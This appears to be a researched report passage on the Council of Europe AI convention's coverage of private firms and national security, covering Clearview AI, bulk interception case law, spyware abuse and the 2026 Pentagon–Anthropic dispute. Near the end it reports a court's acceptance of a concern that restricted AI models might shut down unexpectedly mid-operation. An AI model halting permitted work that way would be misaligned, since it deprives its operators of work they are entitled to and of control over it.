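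Clearview is also testing a tool that takes a match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses and associates (Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*). The company says that police do not have the tool yet and that people would have to check its results. The AI convention's exemption for research could apply while the tool is a prototype, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

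### Public searches and private collecting

The AI convention would treat the parts of this business differently.

| Activity | Who does it | Treatment under the AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| An officer searches for a face | Public body | All duties apply, unless the search protects national security |
| A company looks for people on a list an agency has sent it | Private firm acting for a public body | The same |
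| An agency buys access to a finished product | Public body | Duties apply to the purchase, but it is unclear whether they extend to how the firm made the product |
| A company copies faces from the internet before any agency asks | Private firm | The government applies the treaty's principles and duties, or takes "other appropriate measures" |

In the United States, contractors already commonly search for people on lists supplied by government agencies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sends tens of thousands of names to contractors, who search databases and use AI to help find them, according to an American Immigration Council analysis reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the United States ratified the convention, it would be responsible for the contractors' work much as if its own officials had done it.

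Clearview's copying is different because no agency tells the company whose face to collect. A government that applied the full treaty to private firms would need rules on privacy, transparency and risk for this kind of collection. If it chose "other appropriate measures" instead, it might settle for voluntary guidance.

Even the EU's promise to regulate firms may not cover Clearview. The EU's declaration concerns firms that sell or use AI in the EU. Its AI Act bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, but only if someone sells or uses the system in the EU, or uses its results there. A company that copies Europeans' photographs to sell searches to American police probably falls outside both, so regulators would have to rely on data protection law.

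### When an agency buys a finished product

Paragraph 28 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report extends the full duties to "public procurement and contracting" and to work that public bodies delegate to private firms or direct them to do.

On a narrow reading, this covers the agency's decision to buy and the searches that Clearview runs for it. It does not cover Clearview's copying of the photographs, because nobody delegated that to the company, which started before the contract and would continue without it. On a broader reading, the agency must also consider how Clearview got the photographs. The treaty covers an AI system's whole life, including data collection, and the drafters meant this to apply "no matter which actor is involved".

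The broader reading is more convincing for risk assessments, because an agency can hardly judge the risks of a face database without asking whose faces are in it and how they got there. But even on this reading, the agency only has to assess and reduce the risks. It could still buy the product after recording that the company had copied billions of photographs without consent and limiting who may run searches.

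Paragraph 29 applies the looser rule to any private activity that the full duties do not cover. Being private therefore does not put a firm's AI entirely outside the treaty, but the government may have promised very little about it. A government could declare under paragraph 30 that the full duties apply to any product or data a public body buys. Norway's declaration already has this effect because it applies them to all private firms.

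Cushing and Masnick note in *clearview* that American agencies also buy phone location records from data brokers. A broker may have gathered those records without using AI. The convention would apply once an agency put them into an AI system, or bought them for that purpose, but it might not apply if an analyst simply looked someone up in them.

### Canada held the police responsible

In February 2021, Canada's privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview had broken Canadian privacy law by collecting people's photographs without consent. In June, the federal commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, had broken the law by using the service. The commissioner reasoned that a public body cannot lawfully collect personal information from a company that collected it unlawfully.

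The police disagreed, arguing that the law did not expressly require them to check a supplier's legal basis. They had also wrongly told the commissioner at first that they were not using Clearview. Their managers apparently did not know that officers had signed up for it, and a public body's duties have little effect without that knowledge.

Clearview left the Canadian market in 2020 but continued to fight the rulings on its data collection. In February 2026, British Columbia's appeal court upheld a decision in favour of the province's privacy commissioner, according to Biometric Update.

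### Fines that Clearview has not paid

European regulators have fined Clearview itself more than €95 million. Italy imposed €20 million in early 2022 (IAPP, *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images*, 2022). Greece and France each imposed the same amount later that year, France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. As far as is publicly known, Clearview has paid nothing. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, calls the case a test of Europe's means of enforcing data protection law and says the test is going badly.

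Some governments had data protection laws that clearly covered private firms, and their regulators used them against Clearview, but its database kept growing. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no office, customers or property in the country that imposed it.

A state law in Clearview's home country achieved more. Since 2008, Illinois has required firms to get informed consent before collecting face scans, and the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued Clearview under that law in 2020. The settlement bars the company from selling to Illinois police, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. After the settlement, Clearview blocked searches of photographs whose data placed them in Illinois and stopped making face templates from images associated with the state.

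The block on photographs is fairly unreliable. The Upper Tribunal's judgment records Clearview's estimate that only 2 per cent of its images came with location data. Clearview also filters out websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses, but a holiday picture of someone from Chicago could easily get past this filter. The ban on sales is much easier to check. In this case, a law on private firms directly limited what the police could buy.

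Lawsuits elsewhere in the United States have been less successful. In July 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a settlement between Clearview and people across the country whose photographs the company had used. The court called the settlement's benefits comparatively "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

### The British dispute over foreign police

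Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. British clients had run 721 searches in a trial that ended in March 2020. By 2022 all the company's customers were outside Britain and worked in law enforcement or national security. Clearview argued that this put it outside British data protection law, which derives from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

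In October 2023 a tribunal agreed with Clearview. It found that the company's work was related to monitoring people's behaviour in Britain, which would normally make a foreign firm subject to the law, but that the law excluded this work because it served foreign governments. The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025.

- **The exclusion is narrower than Clearview claimed.** The GDPR leaves out activities "outside the scope of Union law". The judges read this as referring to matters that EU countries had kept for their own governments, such as national security. They compared the EU to a members' club, whose rules one would not expect to deal with non-members.
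- **Clearview and its customers do separate jobs.** The company called its work and that of the police "two sides of the same coin". The judges replied that the police upload a picture and Clearview then searches its database, which no more merges the two than any other sale involving an exchange of data.
- **A commercial supplier does not share a government's immunity.** International law protects states, and sometimes companies acting as their agents, from foreign regulation. The judges knew of no authority extending this to a company that sells a service independently, and Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent.
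- **Monitoring does not require a person to watch.** Automatically collecting and sorting data so that someone can profile people later may be enough. The law also covers a company whose work is related to monitoring by its customers.

The 2023 tribunal had itself pointed out why the rule on customers' monitoring matters. If the law covered only firms that did their own monitoring, companies could avoid it by having one collect the data and another use it.

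The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether it should pay the fine. In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to an update to the commissioner's statement, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview maintains that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The 2025 decision was the latest known ruling as of early December 2026.

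Clearview's independence from its customers weakened its case in Britain, because an independent seller cannot rely on immunity. Under the AI convention, the same independence would help the company, because data it collects on its own initiative falls under the looser rule. The GDPR also covers the supplier because it includes work "related to" someone else's monitoring, and the convention has no such wording.

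### Buying what a government could not build

One criticism of the AI convention is that optional rules for private firms let governments buy what they could not lawfully produce themselves. This is most persuasive in Europe, where a police force that copied billions of strangers' photographs for its own use would almost certainly violate Article 8 of the ECHR. British DNA and fingerprint records failed the Article 8 test in 2008 even though they came from people suspected of a crime, and most people in Clearview's database have presumably never been suspects.

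The American evidence shows how easily a government agency can buy AI tools. In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection ordered 15 one-year Clearview licences for a total of $225,000, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. Congress had set aside $315 million for the agency's targeting operations in general, so the purchase took less than a thousandth of the budget and needed no vote of its own. Building a similar database would have required far more money, and Congress would have been more likely to notice.

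Some of these purchases involved little competition or notice. In September 2025, ICE agreed to a contract worth up to $9.2 million under a rule that lets an agency skip competitive bidding when only one company can meet its needs (Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*). The stated purposes included investigating assaults on officers, according to 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition to Find People*. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice of its plan to buy six accounts.

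But an agency is still responsible for a search it buys. The AI convention's duties would still apply to the agency, and so would Article 8 in Europe. These purchases also don't show that American law would have stopped the agencies from copying the photographs themselves. The real gap is that a company can create a database without showing that it is necessary or proportionate, and police can then search it for a small fee.

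### Whether rules for buyers are enough

Others would leave private firms to national law and rely on strict duties for public buyers. If most of Clearview's customers are public bodies, those buyers could have a great deal of influence over the company. A government also controls its own contracts, whereas it may never collect a fine from a foreign company.

The Customs and Border Protection contract includes some useful conditions. Clearview must pass a security review before its system handles sensitive information, and report every month who logged in and how many searches they ran. It must also help "as needed" with an initial privacy analysis, which determines whether the agency has to carry out a full privacy assessment.

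Those conditions leave important gaps. The monthly reports do not have to include the reason for a search or whether the match was correct. The contract does not make clear whether Clearview, the agency or both keep the searches and results, although the British tribunals found that Clearview keeps the photographs its customers upload. The agency has published no privacy assessment specific to Clearview. It may have done the initial analysis, which agencies do not usually publish, or it may argue that it is only consulting an outside database and that its existing assessments are enough. This is much the same uncertainty as in paragraph 28 of the explanatory report, and here the agency can resolve it in its own favour.

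An administration can also drop conditions it has set for itself. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection, removed its face recognition policy from its public website while expanding its use of the technology, Biometric Update reported.

The larger problem is that a buyer's duty to check its supplier depends on the law that applies to the supplier. Canada's commissioner could fault the police for buying unlawfully collected photographs only because Canadian privacy law covered the company that collected them. If a government chose weak measures for private firms, collecting the same photographs might be lawful, and a police force could check its supplier carefully and find nothing wrong. Buyers' duties also don't protect people in other countries. Canadian police stopped using Clearview, but the company could still sell searches of Canadians'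 faces elsewhere. In June 2026 the US State Department was moving to buy Clearview licences for police in Colombia, according to Biometric Update.

Governments therefore need rules for both buyers and sellers. Rules for buyers are easier to enforce, and the treaty's parties could start by agreeing that public bodies may buy face or location data only if the supplier shows that it collected the data legally under the laws of the places where the people in it live. Rules for sellers work best in the country where the company is based, as the Illinois settlement suggests. For Clearview that is the United States, which insisted on making the convention's coverage of private firms optional and has not ratified the treaty.

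## Surveillance under a national security exemption

A government does not have to apply the AI convention when its police search Clearview's photographs to find a foreign spy. The same exemption covers the much larger systems that intelligence agencies use to monitor phone and internet traffic. Any limits on these systems must come from other law, which in Europe is mainly the ECHR. Judges applying it have reviewed mass surveillance and demanded stronger safeguards, but have not ended it. Elsewhere the limits depend mostly on national law. In 2026 the United States government blacklisted a company that had insisted on adding its own limits by contract.

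### What the exemption removes

Under Article 3(2), a state does not have to apply the convention's duties on risk assessment, notice, complaints and reporting to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but international law still applies to them. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, preserve the essence of those rights and, where a state's existing treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. For European governments, these are roughly the tests in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

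Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". During the negotiations, CINGO, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, based its objections on the ECHR. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) points out that a state must ratify the ECHR to join the organisation, which describes that treaty as the cornerstone of all its work. This is a strong argument. If Strasbourg judges can examine what intelligence agencies do, an AI treaty from the same organisation could at least have required those agencies to assess their risks.

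Campaigners also fear that a government could call almost anything national security. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers ordinary police work. But the convention does not define national security, and each government decides which of its activities qualify.

### Bulk interception before the Strasbourg court

Under the ECHR, a government can cite national security to justify interfering with someone's private life, but it has to defend that justification in court. The most important test of this rule was *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that American and British agencies were collecting communications on a huge scale. Civil liberties groups and journalists brought three cases against Britain at the European Court of Human Rights between 2013 and 2015. According to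 ASIL, they believed the agencies had probably intercepted some of their messages.

The cases concerned bulk interception by GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. GCHQ tapped cables that carry internet traffic, and computers searched the traffic for "selectors" such as email addresses. Analysts then examined some of the results. A minister signed the warrants, which did not have to name anyone.

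In May 2021 the Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, ruled that such a system needs "end-to-end safeguards" because the intrusion grows at each stage.

| Stage | Main safeguards required | British rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting traffic | Approval by a body independent of the government | A minister approved the warrant |
| Searching it | The warrant application describes the types of selector; staff get internal approval before using one linked to a particular person | Neither was required |
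| Examining results | Clear rules on what analysts may read and use | Broadly adequate |
| Keeping and sharing material | Time limits, deletion, and precautions before passing it on | Broadly adequate |
| Throughout and afterwards | Independent supervision and a way to complain | Adequate |

The judges assessed the system as a whole, so a strong safeguard could partly make up for a weak one. They thought well of Britain's independent commissioner and of the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints. But the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* describes the failings in approval and selectors as "fundamental deficiencies", and the court unanimously found a violation of Article 8. Voorhoof (2021) explains that it also found a violation of journalists' freedom of expression, because the rules did not properly protect their sources. Analysts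 could search for a reporter's confidential material without a judge or similar body first deciding whether the search was justified.

However, Milford (2021), a barrister from the chambers that acted for the British government, emphasises that bulk interception can be compatible with the ECHR in principle. Governments have wide freedom to decide what kind of system they need, but less freedom over its safeguards. The court did not require governments to suspect people before collecting their messages, or to tell them afterwards, provided that people could complain without proof of interception. By twelve votes to five, it also accepted Britain's rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies.

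Big Brother Watch's *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe's highest human rights court* (2021) stresses the other half of the ruling, which is that bulk surveillance across Europe will now need independent approval in advance. Both readings are correct, because the court set conditions for a power that the applicants had hoped it would end.

### How British law changed

Britain had replaced the law at issue before the judgment. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk interception warrant, and the commissioners' office inspects how agencies use their powers. The new Act addressed the most serious failing, but the ruling came too late to have caused the change. Snowden's disclosures, several official reviews and the pending cases all put pressure on Parliament, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

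The ruling's effect on journalists is clearer. The 2016 Act still let analysts search intercepted material for a reporter's sources without prior independent approval. After the judgment, the government amended the Act to require that approval.

Parliament has since relaxed other rules, partly to help agencies use AI. Intelligence agencies hold bulk personal datasets, which are large files mostly about people of no interest to them. The agencies argued that the strict rules for these datasets made it too hard to train machine-learning systems, even on public material. A 2024 amendment created lighter rules for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A judicial commissioner normally approves a category of such data, and the agency can then authorise individual datasets within it.

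As after Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police, the state kept the power and got better procedures for using it. Those procedures are worth having because a commissioner can refuse a warrant before anyone collects a message. But the interception case took eight years from first complaint to final judgment, and it depended on a leak. Lawsuits are likely to be rare when an agency never has to disclose the system.

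### Spyware against politicians and journalists

Poland and Greece show how far a government can stretch the national security label. Commercial spyware can copy a phone's messages and switch on its microphone, and in both countries its targets included people who were not plausible threats to the state. Spyware does not need AI to work, so the AI convention might not cover it, but a government could apply the same label to an AI tool.

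Poland's anti-corruption agency bought Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, with 25 million zlotys from a justice ministry fund meant largely for crime victims. In 2019 the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's election campaign, was hacked dozens of times, according to the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. After the government lost power in 2023, the new justice minister told parliament that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Courts had approved many of the operations, often without knowing what the software could do.

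In May 2024 the Strasbourg court ruled that Poland's secret surveillance laws violated Article 8, in a case brought by lawyers and activists. Poland has been slower to hold officials accountable. A parliamentary committee began investigating in 2024, but the Constitutional Tribunal, which the previous government had filled with its allies, declared the committee unlawful, and several witnesses then refused to appear. Prosecutors want to try Zbigniew Ziobro, the former justice minister, over the use of the fund. He denies wrongdoing. Hungary granted him asylum in January 2026, while Orbán was still in office.

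Greece's intelligence service cited national security when it tapped the phones of Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, in 2020 and Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament, in 2021. Androulakis was about to become leader of an opposition party. Prosecutors had approved both operations. Both men were also targets of Predator, spyware that the government denies buying or using. When the tapping became public in 2022, the head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned. The prime minister called the tapping of Androulakis legal but wrong.

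Koukakis had asked Greece's communications privacy authority whether anyone was tapping his phone. In March 2021, before the authority answered, parliament barred it from telling people they had been under surveillance for national security reasons. Greece's highest administrative court found this ban unconstitutional in 2024, after Androulakis challenged it. That July, a Supreme Court prosecutor found no evidence that state agencies had used Predator. In February 2026, in a trial with no state officials among the defendants, an Athens court convicted four people linked to the companies that sold Predator, but suspended their sentences pending appeal.

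In both countries, an official outside the intelligence service had to approve the surveillance, but this did not prevent the abuse. Prior approval, the main safeguard in *Big Brother Watch*, is of limited use if the official hears only the agency's side and does not know which tool the agency will use. Researchers who examined the phones and journalists who pursued the story did more to expose the abuse than any official overseer.

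### Who suspends rights in an emergency

Nobody can yet measure how governments use the national security exemption in Article 3(2) of the AI convention. The closest evidence concerns derogations, in which a government temporarily suspends some treaty rights during an emergency. The ECHR, the American Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights all allow derogations, but on stricter terms than Article 3(2).

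| | Derogation from the covenant | AI convention's exemption |
|---|---|---|
| When it is available | A proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation | Whenever an activity relates to national security interests |
| Notice | The government tells the UN which rights it is suspending and why | None |
| Duration | Temporary | No limit |
| Outside review | The UN Human Rights Committee can examine it | None under the convention |

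Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), counted 586 derogations from the three treaties by 33 states. Peru filed 264 of them, largely because its constitution limits each state of emergency to 60 days, after which the government must declare it again. To find out which states derogate, they compared 1,193 observations from 1977 to 2007, each covering one country in a year when it faced an emergency and belonged to at least one of the treaties.

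Only about a fifth of eligible states derogated. With other factors held constant, the odds of derogating were about 2.5 times as high for stable democracies as for other states, and about twice as high for countries with a court that could rule on the government's actions. Aid from the United States and the EU, and trade with them, made no detectable difference. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that leaders derogate mainly to reassure voters and judges at home that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. Governments that face neither free elections nor strong courts can violate the treaty without derogating. The measure of courts is crude because it records whether such a court exists, not whether it is effective, but the result fits the finding that liberal democracies enter more reservations.

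Derogating does not always protect a government from the courts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Its highest court and later the Strasbourg court accepted that there was an emergency but held the derogation invalid, because the detention power applied only to foreigners. Derogations can also last for decades. Israel's from the covenant has been in place since 1991.

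Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, compared human rights violations during and outside derogation periods from 1981 to 2008. Autocracies violated more rights while a derogation was in force, including rights that the covenant never allows them to suspend. Partly democratic states violated some rights more, and democracies showed no statistically significant change. These findings suggest that the covenant's limits on emergency powers fail in autocracies, where people most need them. They don't show that derogating causes governments to violate more rights, because the emergency itself may have caused much of the extra abuse.

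Research on COVID-19 is somewhat more encouraging. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) tracked 139 countries weekly from March 2020 to June 2021. Countries at high risk of democratic decline were more likely to derogate from the covenant, and those that did were less likely to adopt abusive or discriminatory policies than those that did not. However, the study's index of democratic decline is based on rights violations during the pandemic, so it partly measures the same thing as the outcomes. Governments that notified the UN of a derogation may also have been more careful from the start. *Pandemic Pass?* notes that the countries that derogated during the pandemic were not mainly the strong democracies that earlier research would predict.

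If derogations do restrain governments, the public notice is probably part of the reason, because courts and campaigners can use it to see what to check. The parties to the AI convention could adopt a mild version of this, in which each government tells the others which broad categories of AI it has exempted and reconsiders the list every few years, without revealing any operation. The conference could only recommend this, and governments with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree.

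### Signatories outside the ECHR

Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed the AI convention but are not bound by the ECHR. All five are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Canada and Uruguay also let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, but its findings are not binding in the way Strasbourg judgments are. Uruguay has a stronger check because it accepts the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

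If one of the other four governments used a secret AI system to monitor its citizens' messages, those citizens would have no international court to turn to. They would depend on national constitutions, judges and overseers. These can be strong, but the AI convention's exemption removes more protection there than in Europe, because those countries have no equivalent of the *Big Brother Watch* judgment.

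### American rules for national security AI

In October 2024, a month after signing the AI convention, the Biden administration issued a memorandum and a framework on AI in national security. The framework barred some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess risks, test the system and train the staff who oversaw it. They also had to keep an inventory, though officials could grant waivers.

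These rules partly overlapped with the convention's articles on risk, but they applied to national security, which the convention exempts. The convention did not require them, so they show that a government can regulate security uses when it wants to. But they were a president's instructions to agencies, and a later president could change them without asking Congress. In January 2025 Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies.

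On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Defense Department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A company that accepts the clause cannot forbid a use that the law permits, so what the law says matters much more. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, thought the law was inadequate.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that AI enabled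 kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions. Even if the department had accepted them, outsiders would have had little way of knowing whether it complied.

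On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use emergency production powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Its chief executive said the agreement also reflected principles against mass domestic surveillance.

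Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down one designation, the wider ban on agencies and the order to contractors | Upheld the other designation, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |
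| View of the security risk | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | Reasonable to fear that a restricted model could fail during an operation |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the government's reasons unconvincing partly because its actions contradicted them. The day after the department finalised the designation, a senior official emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

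The majority in Washington was more deferential. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September, the majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, having called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

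Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier should not have a "private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). He has a point, since nobody elected Anthropic and another company could choose much worse restrictions. But his argument depends on how well the law limits those operations. If agencies can legally buy Americans' location records and use AI to assemble them into profiles, "any lawful use" permits a great deal of surveillance.

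The AI convention would have done little to settle the dispute even if the United States had ratified it. The treaty excludes national defence, which covers autonomous weapons, and the government could have placed the military's surveillance under the national security exemption in Article 3(2). The full duties would normally apply, however, to an immigration office using Claude to search the same location records for a routine case. Neither American court decided whether mass surveillance of Americans with AI would be legal. Judge Lin's order protected Anthropic from punishment for its criticism but left the department free to buy from a company that asks for fewer limits.
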